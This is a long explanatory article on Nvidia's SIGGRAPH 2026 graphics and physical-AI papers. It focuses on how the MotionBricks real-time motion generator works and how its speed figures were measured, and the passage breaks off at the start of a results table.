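# Nvidia's 22 physical AI papers at SIGGRAPH 2026: generating 3D scenes and controlling robot motion

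## What did Nvidia present in July 2026?

In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia presented a set of research papers at SIGGRAPH, the main annual conference on computer graphics. Nvidia counted 21 papers and some reporters counted 22. The papers describe methods for generating human movement, repairing 3D scans of real places, computing how light falls in a scene, and simulating materials such as snow and sand. Nvidia announced them together as work on simulation and "physical AI", its name for AI systems that perceive, predict or act in the physical world or a simulation of it. Graphics researchers first developed methods like these for films and games, and Nvidia says they are now useful for training robots as well.

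SIGGRAPH ran from 19 to 23 July at the Los Angeles Convention Center. It was the 53rd conference run by a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing researchers. SIGGRAPH (2026) reported more than 9,500 attendees from 69 countries. The event is part academic meeting and part trade fair, with an animation festival and an art gallery. On 20 July, three of Nvidia's research and engineering leaders gave a keynote, and Nvidia published a long post of announcements that covered product news first and research last.

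### How a paper gets into SIGGRAPH

Nvidia's keynote was a sponsored slot, according to a SIGGRAPH press release of 6 July 2026, but its papers went through peer review. According to SIGGRAPH's call for submissions, *Technical Papers*, authors submitted complete papers by 22 January 2026 with their names removed. Two senior members of a committee of about 100 handled each paper and recruited at least three other experts. Together they wrote at least four full reviews without knowing who the authors were. In March, the authors had a week to reply in up to 1,000 words. The committee then either rejected the paper or accepted it on condition that the authors made certain changes, and one committee member checked the revised version before the acceptance became final.

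SIGGRAPH 2026 received a record 1,124 submissions, according to Computer Graphics World's *SIGGRAPH 2026 welcomes computer graphics innovations with real-world impact* (2026). SIGGRAPH's (2026) list of conditional acceptances has 327 entries, or about 29% of submissions, which is near the top of the conference's usual range of 20 to 30%. Nvidia's 22 papers make up about one in fifteen of those entries. No team with an Nvidia affiliation won any of the five Best Paper Awards.

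Acceptance at SIGGRAPH is a weaker sign of strong evidence than one might expect. A handful of experts judged each of Nvidia's papers new and adequately supported, but they did not have to rerun the experiments. Papers in SIGGRAPH's journal track appear in *ACM Transactions on Graphics* and should be thoroughly tested. The conference track limits submissions to seven pages plus references and figures, and SIGGRAPH tells its reviewers to be less demanding about validation to make room for riskier and earlier work. In both tracks, reviewers must read the paper but may ignore the supplementary code and videos. Authors need not compare their method with rivals that have no public code or data, or with recent papers that have not been peer reviewed.

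A research paper describes a method and reports how it performed in the researchers' own tests, sometimes with code that others can try. Nvidia also showed products that week, and much of the press coverage didn't distinguish them from the papers. Cosmos 3 Edge is a "world model", a network that predicts how a scene will develop. With 4 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The Synthetic Video Detector scores footage for signs that an AI generated it. In Nvidia's tests, it was 92% accurate on uncompressed video and 82% accurate at 50% compression. Several makers of creative software, including Adobe and Epic Games, were also connecting their tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such links. The paper committee had no part in any of this work.

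### Nvidia's theme, and the problem behind it

Rev Lebaredian, Nvidia's vice president of physical AI simulation technology, said of the papers in a press briefing quoted in AEC Magazine's *Nvidia backs hybrid AI to reshape computer graphics*, "All are grounded in 3D and physics, and all are directable by creators." "Grounded in 3D" means that each thing in the scene has a position and shape, and the picture on the screen comes from that geometry. "Physics" means that things fall, collide, bend and reflect light roughly as real things do. "Directable" means that a person should be able to decide what happens in the scene.

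The last part addresses a common complaint about image and video generators. They can turn a sentence into a picture in seconds, but getting one particular picture is much harder. Suppose a director likes a generated shot but wants the lamp ten centimetres further left, with everything else unchanged. The model outputs a grid of pixels, with no separate lamp to move, and a new prompt may well change other parts of the picture too. In conventional 3D software, the lamp is an object with coordinates, so the director can change one number and render the shot again, but somebody first has to model the lamp, the table and the room.

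In its briefing, Nvidia showed a slide comparing the output and control of "traditional graphics", which uses hand-coded algorithms, and "neural graphics", which uses neural networks. Mujtaba (2026) reproduces the slide in *NVIDIA Graphics Research Accelerates Simulation & Physical AI Through 21 Breakthrough Technologies*. Moltenbrey (2026), in *Nvidia plays a strong hand at Siggraph*, concluded that generation can produce any number of images but can't be controlled, so it doesn't help someone with a specific vision. NC State's *Ctrl-G* (2026), the page for a workshop on generative graphics for games at the same conference, also describes control, more than generation, as the central challenge for interactive systems.

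Nvidia combines conventional geometry and simulation with neural networks. Geometry and simulation determine where things are and how they move, and the networks generate what would take people too long to make by hand. In the keynote, Edward Liu, who directs applied deep learning research at the company, said, "Simulation defines the world, generation enriches its appearance and artists direct the outcome." For example, ArtiFixer, one of the papers Nvidia promoted most, uses a generative model to fill the holes in a 3D scan. The result is still a 3D scene that a camera can move through.

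The theme fits the papers less well as a group. Reviewers judged each paper on its own merits, and the common description came from a press briefing. The word "physics" covers very different methods. One paper describes a solver that computes the forces inside snow and sand. Another describes a network trained to predict the light in a scene from its geometry without tracing rays, estimating what a conventional renderer would calculate. Both may be useful, but only the solver works from the laws of motion, and an engineer would want to know which approach produced a given picture.

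### What physical AI has to do with graphics

Nvidia's *What Is Physical AI?* describes physical AI as what lets autonomous machines, such as factory robots and robotaxis, perceive, understand and act in the physical world. Researchers elsewhere use the term similarly. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of the field, defines it as the study of how artificial systems should interact with the physical world. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends (2025)* treats it partly as another name for "embodied AI", meaning AI with sensors and a body, and adds that such systems can improve by exploring and experimenting. A controller for a walking robot fits all these definitions, but a method for making a more convincing wood texture fits only if the term also covers the virtual rooms where the robot trains. Nvidia uses the term broadly enough to include those rooms, so it can list a whole year's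 graphics research as physical AI.

They are counted because robots learn a good deal by trial and error. This is slow on a real machine, and every fall risks breaking something. In a simulator, falls do no damage and many copies of the robot can practise at once. But the practice only helps if the simulated world is enough like the real one. Nvidia made this case in an August 2025 post for the previous SIGGRAPH, with the example of a farm robot that must pick peaches without bruising them. If the simulated peach is firmer than a real one, the robot learns the wrong grip.

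Graphics researchers have spent decades developing the methods needed to build a virtual world for training robots. Some methods turn photographs into 3D scenes. Rendering produces the images that a robot's camera would record, and physics simulation models the contact between hand and object. Character animation provides examples of how bodies move, which matters for humanoid robots because their limbs are arranged like a person's. A SIGGRAPH press release of 1 July 2026 on robotics describes "simulation-first development", in which engineers design, train and check a robot in virtual environments before using it in the physical world. Its examples include work from another company, a Disney Research paper on transferring recorded human motion to humanoid and four-legged robots.

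A film has to look right, but a simulated world for training robots has to be accurate in ways that may not be visible. According to the same 2025 Nvidia post, a chair that a model reconstructs from video can closely resemble the original but collapse when dropped into a physics simulator, because its proportions are slightly off. Friction and weight are even harder to get right, since photographs hardly record them. Because of such errors, a robot that does well in simulation can do worse or fail on a real floor, a loss of performance that engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Good pictures are therefore not enough to show that graphics tools can train robots, and the best evidence is a real robot doing the task.

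Nvidia's main exhibit in July used MotionBricks, a model that generates character movement in real time, to animate a figure on screen and to drive a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Simulated training was already established for walking and similar whole-body movement. Nvidia took newer work to the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026. By then, Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) was describing a shift towards finer tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables. These tasks need more accurate simulation, because a small error in the simulated contact can make a plug jam.

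### How a simulated robot practises

A physics engine is a program that stores the position and velocity of every part of a simulated body and updates them in small time steps, often a few milliseconds each. At regular intervals, a controller reads the body's state and outputs commands for the joints. The engine calculates the resulting forces, including those where the feet touch the ground, and then the body's next state. A scoring rule then gives the controller a high score if the robot is upright and moving as asked, and a low one if it has fallen. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the controller after many such steps so that commands that led to high scores become more likely.

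This takes an enormous amount of practice, so the hardware matters. If a graphics processor simulates 4,096 copies of the robot at normal speed, an hour of computing gives about 170 days of experience. Engineers usually vary the friction, weights and motor strengths from copy to copy. A controller that works across all the variations is more likely to work on the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows.

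### Movement on a screen and movement in a body

Most of the papers on movement use motion clips, which are short recordings of a person's joint positions and rotations in each frame. The clips are kinematic, meaning they record where the body is at each moment but not the forces that moved it. When an animator plays a clip on a screen, a figure that leans too far over does not fall. A foot may slide along the floor or sink into it, which looks bad but does not stop the animation.

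A robot cannot play a clip back like that. Its motors have limited strength, its feet can slip, and it falls over if it leans too far. It needs a controller that measures the state of its body many times a second and corrects its movement. One program can generate a kinematic motion, and a tracking controller can follow it as closely as the physics allows. At SIGGRAPH 2025, Nvidia's researchers used this combination to produce physically plausible parkour stunts, for which recordings are scarce.

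The distinction matters when reading claims about robots, because how well a real robot performs a generated movement depends on both the generator and the controller that keeps the robot upright. A good controller can make a slightly implausible motion work, but it can also depart so far from the motion that the robot stays up without doing what the user asked.

### Tokens, transformers and sampling

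A motion clip with thirty frames a second, and several numbers for each of a few dozen joints, contains thousands of numbers per second, most of them nearly predictable from their neighbours. So researchers often train a pair of networks to compress the data. An encoder turns a short stretch, say four frames, into one compact entry called a latent token, and a decoder turns the token back into frames. A larger model then works only on the tokens, so it has much less data to process. However, the decoder has to estimate any detail the encoder drops, such as the exact moment when a heel touches the ground.

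That larger model is usually a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and updates each one using a weighted mixture of information from the others. It computes the weights from the tokens themselves, so in a clip of someone sitting down, the token for the last step before the chair can draw heavily on the token for the seated pose. The standard design compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. Combining four frames into one token cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of sixteen.

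Models also differ in the order in which they produce their output. An autoregressive model produces it piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before. In symbols, it treats the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This suits interactive use, because a player can change the command halfway and the next piece will reflect the change. The weakness is that the motion can drift, because each piece builds on the model's earlier output, including its mistakes. After a minute, the character may be moving in a way that no recorded person did.

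A diffusion model works from noise. There are many good ways to walk to a chair, and a network that has to give a single best answer tends to give an average of them, which comes out as a vague, floating walk. Diffusion gets round this by picking one possibility at random. During training, a program takes a real clip x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so noise gradually replaces the clip. The network receives the mixture xₜ and t, and learns to estimate the noise or, in many motion models, the clean clip. Given xₜ and t, either can be calculated from the other. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise, makes an estimate, removes some of the noise and repeats, often dozens of times. To steer the result, a user can supply a text description or keyframes (poses the movement must pass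 through), which the network receives as extra input at each step.

Diffusion is well established for generating human movement. ACM SIGGRAPH (2026) gave its doctoral dissertation award that year to Guy Tevet for work combining text-guided diffusion with physically realistic character motion. ARDY, another of Nvidia's papers, combines diffusion with autoregressive generation, using diffusion to produce one short stretch of movement after another.

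### Sixteen milliseconds

Nvidia particularly emphasized speed. A game running at 60 frames a second has about 16.7 milliseconds per frame to handle the player's input, the game's rules, physics, rendering and any neural network, whereas a film studio can leave a computer working on one frame overnight. Robots also need fast computation, because a late balance correction may arrive after the robot has started to fall.

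Diffusion models are poorly suited to such deadlines. If one denoising step takes 5 milliseconds and a model needs 50 of them, the result takes a quarter of a second, or 15 frames. Researchers can train the model to use fewer steps, have it work on tokens instead of full frames, or have it generate a longer stretch of movement at a time. A model that generates half a second of motion at once can take much longer than 16.7 milliseconds without causing stutter, as long as the next stretch is ready before the current one ends.

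But a player who turns the joystick just after a new stretch of movement has begun may wait up to half a second for the character to turn, unless the program discards the rest of the stretch and starts again. Frames per second measures how much movement a model can produce, not how soon the character responds to a new command.

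## Which papers are the 22?

Nvidia's announcement gave a total of 21 papers but no full list. Other public records link at least 15 SIGGRAPH 2026 papers to the company, and possibly as many as 18, so at least three of the 21 remain unidentified.

Nvidia described seven papers in its announcement and named five of them. MotionBricks and ARDY generate human movement, GPC trains a controller for a simulated body, ArtiFixer repairs 3D scans, and VideoNeuMat extracts materials from generated video. The two unnamed papers cover a method for predicting global illumination (all the light in a scene, including light that has bounced off other surfaces) and a solver for snow, sand and elastic solids. A slide from the press briefing, which Mujtaba reproduced, gives the solver paper's title as *Material Point Methods for Stiff Elastoplasticity*. It also shows an eighth paper, *Multi-Layer Reservoir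 Splatting for Temporal Reuse under Disocclusion* (2026).

Nvidia writes in its post that ArtiFixer "also includes" the lighting method, but the two seem to be separate papers. Self Shadow's *SIGGRAPH 2026 Links* (2026), a collection of material from the conference, separately lists *A Generalizable Light Transport 3D Embedding for Global Illumination*, a title that fits Nvidia's description of the method.

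Nvidia's real-time graphics group lists eight SIGGRAPH 2026 papers on its page, seven in the conference track and one in the journal track. Two of them are the reservoir splatting paper and *Real-Time Level-of-Detail Rendering with ReSTIR* (Wang, Kettunen et al., 2026). The summary of a third matches VideoNeuMat. A fourth is about sampling, and a fifth is about training data for generated materials. The remaining three may overlap with other papers in the table below, so the total is uncertain.

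Huang's catalogue, *SIGGRAPH 2026 papers on the web*, gives authors' affiliations, which would help identify the rest, but in September 2026 more than thirty of its sessions still contained only blank entries. These included the sessions on light transport, motion generation and simulation, where most of Nvidia's papers would belong. Only one of the 76 papers in the thirteen finished sessions has an Nvidia author. Two more Nvidia papers appear in a separate list of accepted work.

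Paper Digest's *SIGGRAPH 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) lists authors but not their affiliations. It adds one paper, on boundary path integrals. The second author, Lifan Wu, lists Nvidia as his employer on two other papers at the conference.

| Subject | Paper | What it does | Connection with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | *MotionBricks* | Generates character movement in real time | Nvidia's post |
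| Movement | *ARDY* | Generates movement from typed instructions and pose constraints | Nvidia's post |
| Movement | *GPC* | Trains a reusable controller for simulated bodies | Nvidia's post |
| Simulation | *Material Point Methods for Stiff Elastoplasticity* | Simulates snow, sand and elastic solids | Nvidia's post and slide |
| 3D scans | *ArtiFixer* | Cleans and completes 3D scans | Nvidia's post |
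| Light | *A Generalizable Light Transport 3D Embedding for Global Illumination* | Predicts lighting from a scene's geometry | Nvidia's post, without the title |
| Light | *Multi-Layer Reservoir Splatting for Temporal Reuse under Disocclusion* | Reduces noise where hidden surfaces come into view | Nvidia's slide |
| Light | *Real-Time Level-of-Detail Rendering with ReSTIR* | Keeps useful samples when a model's detail changes | 4 of 6 authors |
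| Light | *Spatio-Temporal Control Variates with ReSTIR for Real-Time Rendering* | Reduces noise in real-time lighting | 1 of 4 authors |
| Light | *Robust Computation of Boundary Path Integrals Using Kernel-Density Estimation* | Calculates how object edges affect changes in an image | At least 1 of 5 authors |
| Light | Journal paper on sampling | Chooses sample points for rendering | Graphics group's page |
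| Materials | *VideoNeuMat* | Extracts reusable materials from generated video | Nvidia's post |
| Materials | Paper on training data for materials | Addresses the limits of simple example materials | Graphics group's page |
| Geometry | *ADS: Random Sampling of Occupancy Functions using Adaptive Delaunay Scaffolding* | Samples points from shapes defined by a function | 1 of 5 authors |
| Geometry | *Fast Sparse Matrix Permutation for Mesh-Based Direct Solvers* | Speeds up a preparatory step in solving large systems of equations | 1 of 8 authors |

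### The papers Nvidia left out of its post

Nvidia's post doesn't mention eight of these fifteen papers. Three of the eight build on ReSTIR, a technique for making path tracing fast enough for games. A path tracer estimates the light at each pixel by following random paths through the scene. Games have time to trace only a few paths per pixel, which leaves the picture grainy, so ReSTIR reuses samples from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames.

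This reuse can fail when a character steps aside and reveals the wall behind, because the renderer may have no usable samples for the newly visible pixels. *Multi-Layer Reservoir Splatting* keeps samples in several layers, so those for a hidden surface are available when it comes back into view. Moving samples between layers would normally require tracing several extra rays, but the method avoids many of them by storing a range of depths. According to the abstract, the revealed areas have much less noise, with a small additional overhead.

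Wang and colleagues let ReSTIR keep reusing samples when a game replaces a detailed 3D model with a simpler one, as games often do when the detail would make little visible difference. Earlier versions needed the model's surface to have the same arrangement of triangles from one frame to the next, so they could not reuse samples across a replacement. The new method carries samples across by matching points on the two versions of the surface.

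*Spatio-Temporal Control Variates with ReSTIR* uses an established statistical method for reducing noise. Suppose a renderer needs the average of a quantity f, and already knows the average of a similar quantity g. It can then estimate only the difference:

average(f) = average(g) + average(f − g)

If g is close to f, the difference varies little, so a few samples give a good estimate. The title suggests that the authors obtain g from nearby pixels and earlier frames. Three of the four authors are at Tsinghua University.

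The journal paper on sampling is about how to choose sample points in general. Some methods optimise the points separately for each pixel, while others use one long sequence designed to cover all possibilities evenly. According to Nvidia's summary, researchers have long treated these as separate approaches.

The boundary path integrals paper is about differentiable rendering, in which a program calculates how an image would change if something in the scene changed slightly. The program can then start with a rough 3D model and adjust it step by step until it matches a photograph. Edges are difficult because a tiny movement can switch a pixel from one object to another, and a smooth calculation misses the jump. Boundary integrals account for this jump, but most leading methods for sampling them tend to break down on surfaces made of very many small triangles, according to Paper Digest's summary.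 The paper's alternative is based on kernel density estimation, which turns scattered samples into a smooth density.

The materials paper responds to a shortage of good training examples for generative models. A simple digital material combines evenly scattered light with a single type of highlight. That is enough for plain plastic, but not for materials such as clear-coated car paint, which produces two highlights of different sharpness.

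The two geometry papers are less closely related to Nvidia's theme. *ADS* draws random points from shapes defined only by an occupancy function, which checks whether a given point is inside the shape. It does this using a mesh that adapts to the shape.

*Fast Sparse Matrix Permutation* makes it faster to reorder large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero. Such systems arise in geometry processing and in simulating cloth or flexible objects. Solvers often reorder the equations first because a good order leaves far fewer numbers to store and process later, but the reordering itself takes time.

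### Is it 21 or 22?

The evidence for 21 is stronger because that is Nvidia's own figure. GamesBeat's *Nvidia brings graphics research breakthroughs to simulation and physical AI* repeats the figure along with much of Nvidia's text, so it isn't an independent count. A conference round-up on the investor site Webull also gives the number as 21.

The figure of 22 may come from a single article. Mujtaba, writing for the hardware site Wccftech, put 21 in his headline and 22 in the text. Two days later, Darth Sahara's (2026) *Nvidia показала 22 разработки для работы с «физикой» с помощью ИИ*, on the Russian site iXBT, gave 22 and cited Wccftech as the source. The same article expands GPC as "Generative Predictive Control", but the paper's own name is "Generative Pretrained Controllers". Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Presents 22 SIGGRAPH Research Projects Focused on Simulation and Physical AI* also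 gives 22, and misspells ArtiFixer as "ArtFixer", as Mujtaba does in places. The shared misspelling suggests copying, although both writers could have relied on the same briefing material.

No way of counting the identifiable papers gives either number. Fifteen to eighteen have a known connection to Nvidia. At most fourteen have a first author who works at Nvidia, because the four papers whose full affiliations are public all have first authors at universities. Eight are described in Nvidia's post or shown on its slide.

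The meaning of the total also depends on the counting rule. If Nvidia counted every paper with at least one of its employees as an author, the 21 could include work like the matrix paper, where the only Nvidia employee among the eight authors also works at the University of Toronto. The total would then reflect how widely Nvidia's researchers collaborate more than how many projects the company led.

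A difference of one could easily come from how SIGGRAPH organises its programme. Besides its own journal and conference papers, it invites some authors to present work that *ACM Transactions on Graphics* accepted separately. Seven of the 76 papers in the finished sessions of Huang's catalogue are of this kind, and at that rate a group of 22 would contain about two. Nvidia could therefore have had 21 papers accepted by SIGGRAPH and presented 22 there, but none of the papers identified so far is known to have been invited this way. Alternatively, somebody may have followed the wording of Nvidia's post and counted ArtiFixer and the lighting method as one paper.

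Anyone adding up Nvidia's appearances at the conference could also count the same work twice, because a project can be listed as both a paper and a demonstration. Self Shadow puts both MotionBricks and the lighting method under Emerging Technologies, SIGGRAPH's programme of demonstrations. They could still be technical papers too, since at least five other entries under that heading appear as papers in Huang's catalogue.

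### How many concern robots or physics?

Only three of the fifteen identified papers clearly involve robots or the mechanics of moving objects: MotionBricks, which Nvidia used to drive a real robot; GPC, which controls a body in a physics simulator; and the solver for snow and sand. The total is four, or about a quarter, if one includes ARDY, which generates movement that a robot might later follow. Eight, or just over half, are about light and materials.

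The true share could be higher, because the available records cover rendering more fully. Nvidia's graphics group has a public list of its papers, while the sessions on simulation and motion in Huang's catalogue are still blank. But even if all fifteen papers are among the 22 and the other seven are all about robots or physics, the share would be only half.

The papers on light and materials count as "physical AI" only because Nvidia uses the term broadly, so the label is misleading for anyone who expects mostly robotics.

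### What was public before July

Authors had submitted their papers in January, so the research was several months old when Nvidia promoted it. The preprint for MotionBricks, the company's main exhibit, appeared on 27 April 2026, twelve weeks before Nvidia's keynote.

A dataset on Hugging Face lists preprint identifiers, where they exist, for other accepted papers. The first four digits of each identifier give the year and month the preprint first appeared. The dataset doesn't list affiliations, so it can help date Nvidia's papers but not find the missing ones.

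## How does MotionBricks generate movement in real time?

MotionBricks generates movement by filling the gap between a character's last few poses and one or more target poses up to about two seconds ahead. Animators call this in-betweening and have long done it by hand, drawing the key poses first and then the frames between them. A game can't prepare key poses in advance because the player's next action is unknown, so MotionBricks first turns the player's commands into target poses. Neural networks then generate the frames that lead to them. On a fast desktop graphics card, this takes about 2 milliseconds, well within a game's limit of 16.7 milliseconds per frame.

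### What games use now

Most games organise movement in an animation graph. Each state, such as standing or walking, contains one or more motion clips, and the links between states determine when the character can change from one to another. When the player pushes the stick forward, the game follows the link from standing to walking and blends the two clips. The graph gives animators close control over quality, but every new action needs its own clips and links to the actions before and after it.

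*MotionBricks* (Wang, Dionne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a big-budget game such as Assassin's Creed, whose animation graph may contain more than 15,000 animations and 5,000 states, nested up to 12 levels deep. Connecting every state directly to every other would take about 25 million links. Designers build only the links they expect to need, and even that takes a large studio. The example comes from Holden's 2018 talk at a game developers' conference, *Character Control with Neural Networks and Machine Learning*, in which he argued that the usual methods were starting to suffer from the size of such systems. *Learned Motion Matching* (Holden, Kanoun and colleagues, 2020) reported that big-budget games often contained tens of thousands of unique animations.

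Motion matching removes many of the links. The game keeps long recordings of movement in a database and, every few frames, searches for the recorded frame that best fits the situation. Ubisoft's *Introducing Learned Motion Matching* explains that the game stores a short list of numbers for each recorded frame, including the positions and velocities of the feet, the velocity of the hips and the path the body is about to take. To search, the game makes the same kind of list from the character's current pose and the path the player has asked for, finds the closest match and plays the recording from there.

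Motion matching only plays back what is in its database, so if it has one recording of somebody walking and another of somebody drinking, it cannot make a character drink while walking. The database also takes up a lot of memory. Ubisoft reduced one large controller from 590 MB to 8.5 MB by training neural networks to imitate the search, but deliberately kept the resulting movement the same. According to Wang and colleagues, studios still typically use motion matching to move characters from place to place, as one part of a larger animation graph.

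### The loop

MotionBricks keeps a buffer of frames it has already generated, and the game displays them one by one. The networks run only when the command changes or the buffer is getting short:

```
while the game is running:
    read the player's command or the game event
    if the command has changed, or few frames are left:
        keyframes    = smart primitive(character's state, command)
        length, path = root module(keyframes)
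        tokens       = pose module(path, keyframes, length)
        frames       = decoder(tokens, path, keyframes, length)
        update the buffer with the new frames
    display the next frame and update the character's state
```

Each pass through the four stages produces between 12 and 64 frames at 30 frames a second, or 0.4 to 2.1 seconds of movement. Each pass starts from the character's four most recent frames, so the new movement continues from the body's current pose. The system is autoregressive in this sense, but it generates all the frames within a pass together.

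### From a command to keyframes

A "smart primitive" is the part of the program that turns a command or event into keyframes, using ordinary game code and a few stored poses. Smart primitives come in two types, one for moving around and one for interacting with objects. Developers can add new primitives without retraining the networks.

Smart locomotion starts with a rough guess about where the character should be in one second. Suppose a character is standing still and the player asks it to move forward at 2 metres a second. Simple extrapolation puts the target 2 metres ahead, but that would require the character to reach full speed instantly. The program therefore smooths the movement as if a spring were pulling the body towards the target, with just enough damping to stop it oscillating:

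r(t) = g + e^(−γt) · [(r₀ − g) + (v₀ + γ(r₀ − g)) · t]

Here g is the extrapolated target, r₀ and v₀ are the current position and velocity, and γ sets how strongly the spring pulls. With γ = 4, chosen for illustration, the character in the example gets to 2 − 10e⁻⁴, or about 1.8 metres, after one second, and the program places the target there.

It then chooses a pose for the body at that point. For a zombie walk, it takes a pose from a short clip of somebody walking like a zombie and puts it at the target. For a style between two others, it can blend individual poses, whereas game engines usually blend whole clips. Designers would normally have to line up the pose with the character's footsteps, because a target with the left foot forward makes no sense if the left foot has just landed. MotionBricks works even with badly timed poses, partly because the networks can adjust the timing and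 partly because the program usually replans before the character reaches the target. The pose influences the style of the walk, but the character doesn't have to match it exactly.

Exact poses matter more when a character interacts with an object. A "smart object", such as a ledge that a character can climb, comes with its own sets of keyframes. One set might show the hands on the edge and another the character standing on top. The developer gives each set a number, τ, that determines how strictly the character must follow it. If τ is 0, the character must reach that pose before moving on, which suits the moment when the hands grip the ledge. If τ is 5, it can move on to the next set up to five frames early, which suits a preparatory crouch that would look stiff if every character performed it in full.

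The object also has an invisible box around it, and the character can begin the interaction after entering the box. The program can rotate the keyframes around the object to match the character's approach, so the same few poses work from different directions. For a portable object such as a sword, the developer also specifies where it attaches to the hand. For a fall, the program measures the height, treats the body as a projectile to calculate where it will land, and puts a landing pose there. Wang and colleagues report that people without animation expertise needed less than ten minutes to set up either type of primitive.

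### Duration and path

Next, the root module predicts how long the movement should take and what path the body should follow. The root is the pelvis's position projected onto the ground and the direction the pelvis faces.

The root module is a transformer with 16 slots, each covering four frames, for a maximum of 64 frames. It first assigns a probability to each permitted length (12 frames, 16 frames and so on) and picks the most likely one or draws one at random. It then predicts the path for that length. Choosing the length helps it handle commands that the body cannot carry out. For example, if a player asks a crawling character to move at running speed, the target may be three metres away. With a fixed duration of one second, the character would move too fast for a crawl, but the root module can allow more time.

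For walking, the primitive may supply only one or two poses and a velocity, while picking something up may require hand positions in several consecutive frames. The networks still need an input for each missing constraint, and zero could be ambiguous because it is also a valid position. MotionBricks instead uses a learned "mask embedding", a set of numbers that stands for a missing constraint. During training, the researchers gave the pose module and the decoder between 0 and 10 keyframes at random times, and varied the root module's constraints in a similar way. The networks learned to work with almost any combination of constraints, so a new kind of primitive needs no further training.

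### Poses as tokens

The pose module generates the rest of the body's motion along the path. It works with latent tokens from a separately trained encoder, which produces one time step for every four frames, so a 64-frame stretch lasting 2.1 seconds becomes 16 steps.

The encoder receives each joint's rotation in the scene's fixed coordinates and its position relative to the root, but not the root's path. People move their arms and legs in much the same way when they walk at slightly different speeds. Leaving out the path lets the model reuse the same tokens on many paths, instead of needing different ones for each speed.

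The researchers' "multi-head" tokenizer uses several small codebooks instead of one large one. A codebook is a fixed list of entries, and the encoder has to express each time step using entries from these lists. It divides its output z into K parts and replaces each part with the closest entry in the corresponding codebook:

code k = the entry e in codebook k that minimises ‖zₖ − e‖²

Each of the 16 time steps has K codes, one from each codebook. Four codebooks of 256 entries each would contain only 1,024 entries but could represent 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A single codebook would need 4.3 billion entries to do the same, and most of them would never come up in training. Splitting the code also makes a wrong prediction less harmful, because the other codes for that time step may still be right. Earlier systems sometimes gave separate codes to separate body parts, but in MotionBricks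 training determines what each codebook represents.

The pose module is the largest of the networks, with 150 million parameters. It was trained to predict hidden tokens in a sequence from the visible tokens, the path and the keyframes. In use, all the tokens start out hidden. MotionBricks usually fills them all in at once, while similar models take several passes, keeping the predictions with the highest confidence each time and redoing the rest.

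Using a single pass is a large part of why MotionBricks is faster than diffusion models, which often need dozens. The disadvantage is that the network cannot adjust one token to fit another. But the path, the duration and at least some of the poses are already known by this point, so there are fewer ways the tokens can conflict.

### Back to continuous movement

The decoder expands the 16 time steps to 32 and then to 64, adding information about the path at each stage. It receives the original keyframes again because the tokens describe a pose only approximately and could put a climber's hand beside the ledge. The decoder uses the exact positions in the keyframes to correct such errors.

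The decoder outputs joint positions, rotations and velocities, along with labels for which parts of the body are touching the ground. It also makes a final adjustment to the path to fit the footsteps. This is the fourth version of the path, after the extrapolation, the spring-smoothed estimate and the root module's prediction.

The researchers tested this separation of path and pose by keeping the tokens fixed while compressing or stretching the path. The decoder adapted the steps, and foot sliding stayed low even after large changes. The feet would have slid if the decoder had moved the same poses along a longer path. A game can adjust the path this way to make a character end up at an exact spot without generating new tokens.

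### What the speed figures mean

Wang and colleagues report a latency of 2 milliseconds and a throughput of 15,000 frames a second on a desktop computer with an RTX 5090, a high-end Nvidia graphics card. They do not state the batch size, the number of requests the card handled at once, but the figures would fit a batch of one. At 2 milliseconds each, the card can complete 500 requests a second, so 15,000 frames a second would mean 30 frames, or one second of movement, per request.

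Thirty frames is less than half the maximum of 64. The same calculation gives about 64 frames per call for the rival methods in the paper's comparison, so the throughput figures don't seem to measure quite the same thing. If MotionBricks generated 64 frames in 2 milliseconds, its throughput would be 32,000 frames a second. The researchers also took some of the rivals' latencies from those methods' original papers, and those tests may have run on slower hardware.

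*MotionBricks Is Now Something You Can Run* (Maier, 2026) reports more informative timings for the version Nvidia released later. One request took 2.5 milliseconds on an older RTX 4090, or 1.3 milliseconds with lower-precision arithmetic. A batch of 32 requests took 5.3 milliseconds, a rate of about 6,000 a second, so a game could animate a crowd in little more time than a few individual characters would take. These figures come from Nvidia's documentation and exclude the time needed to prepare the input and decode the output.

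The networks also don't have to run for every frame. With ten updates a second at 2 milliseconds each, one character would use the graphics card 2% of the time. However, games also need the card for rendering, and the model is large. The released versions have about 200 million parameters, which take up roughly 400 MB at two bytes each. That is nearly fifty times the size of Ubisoft's compressed controller, but MotionBricks covers far more kinds of movement, and its main benefit is reducing the work people have to do.

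Short computing times also help reduce the delay described earlier, when a player changes direction just after a new stretch of movement has begun. MotionBricks replans as soon as the command changes and replaces the frames that no longer apply. The character still has to finish shifting its weight before it can turn convincingly, and the paper doesn't measure how long that takes.

### How the researchers tested it

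The main dataset contains about 700 hours of motion capture from 163 performers, split into about 350,000 clips. It is proprietary, but an open subset contains about 140,000 of the clips. The researchers held back 10% of the full dataset for testing. They chose half of the test clips at random and selected the other half by type of movement, so that this second half would differ as much as possible from the training clips.

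They also trained and tested the system on a 140-hour part of the same collection and on two open datasets. HumanML3D is a standard collection of human movement, and LaFAN1-G1 is a small one that the researchers adapted to the Unitree G1 robot's skeleton.

For comparison, the researchers retrained six other in-betweening methods on each dataset. Conditional In-betweening, Two-stage Transformers and Delta-interpolator predict a single answer directly. CondMDI and CLoSD's planner use diffusion. MMM uses tokens, but with one codebook and without separating the path from the pose. Each method received the start and target poses from a test clip and generated the movement between them.

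The results on the full dataset were:

| Method | Time (ms) | FID | Jitter (m/s²) | Foot sliding (mm per frame) | Largest joint error at target (cm) | Reached target | Viewer rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | 0.022 | 3.47 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
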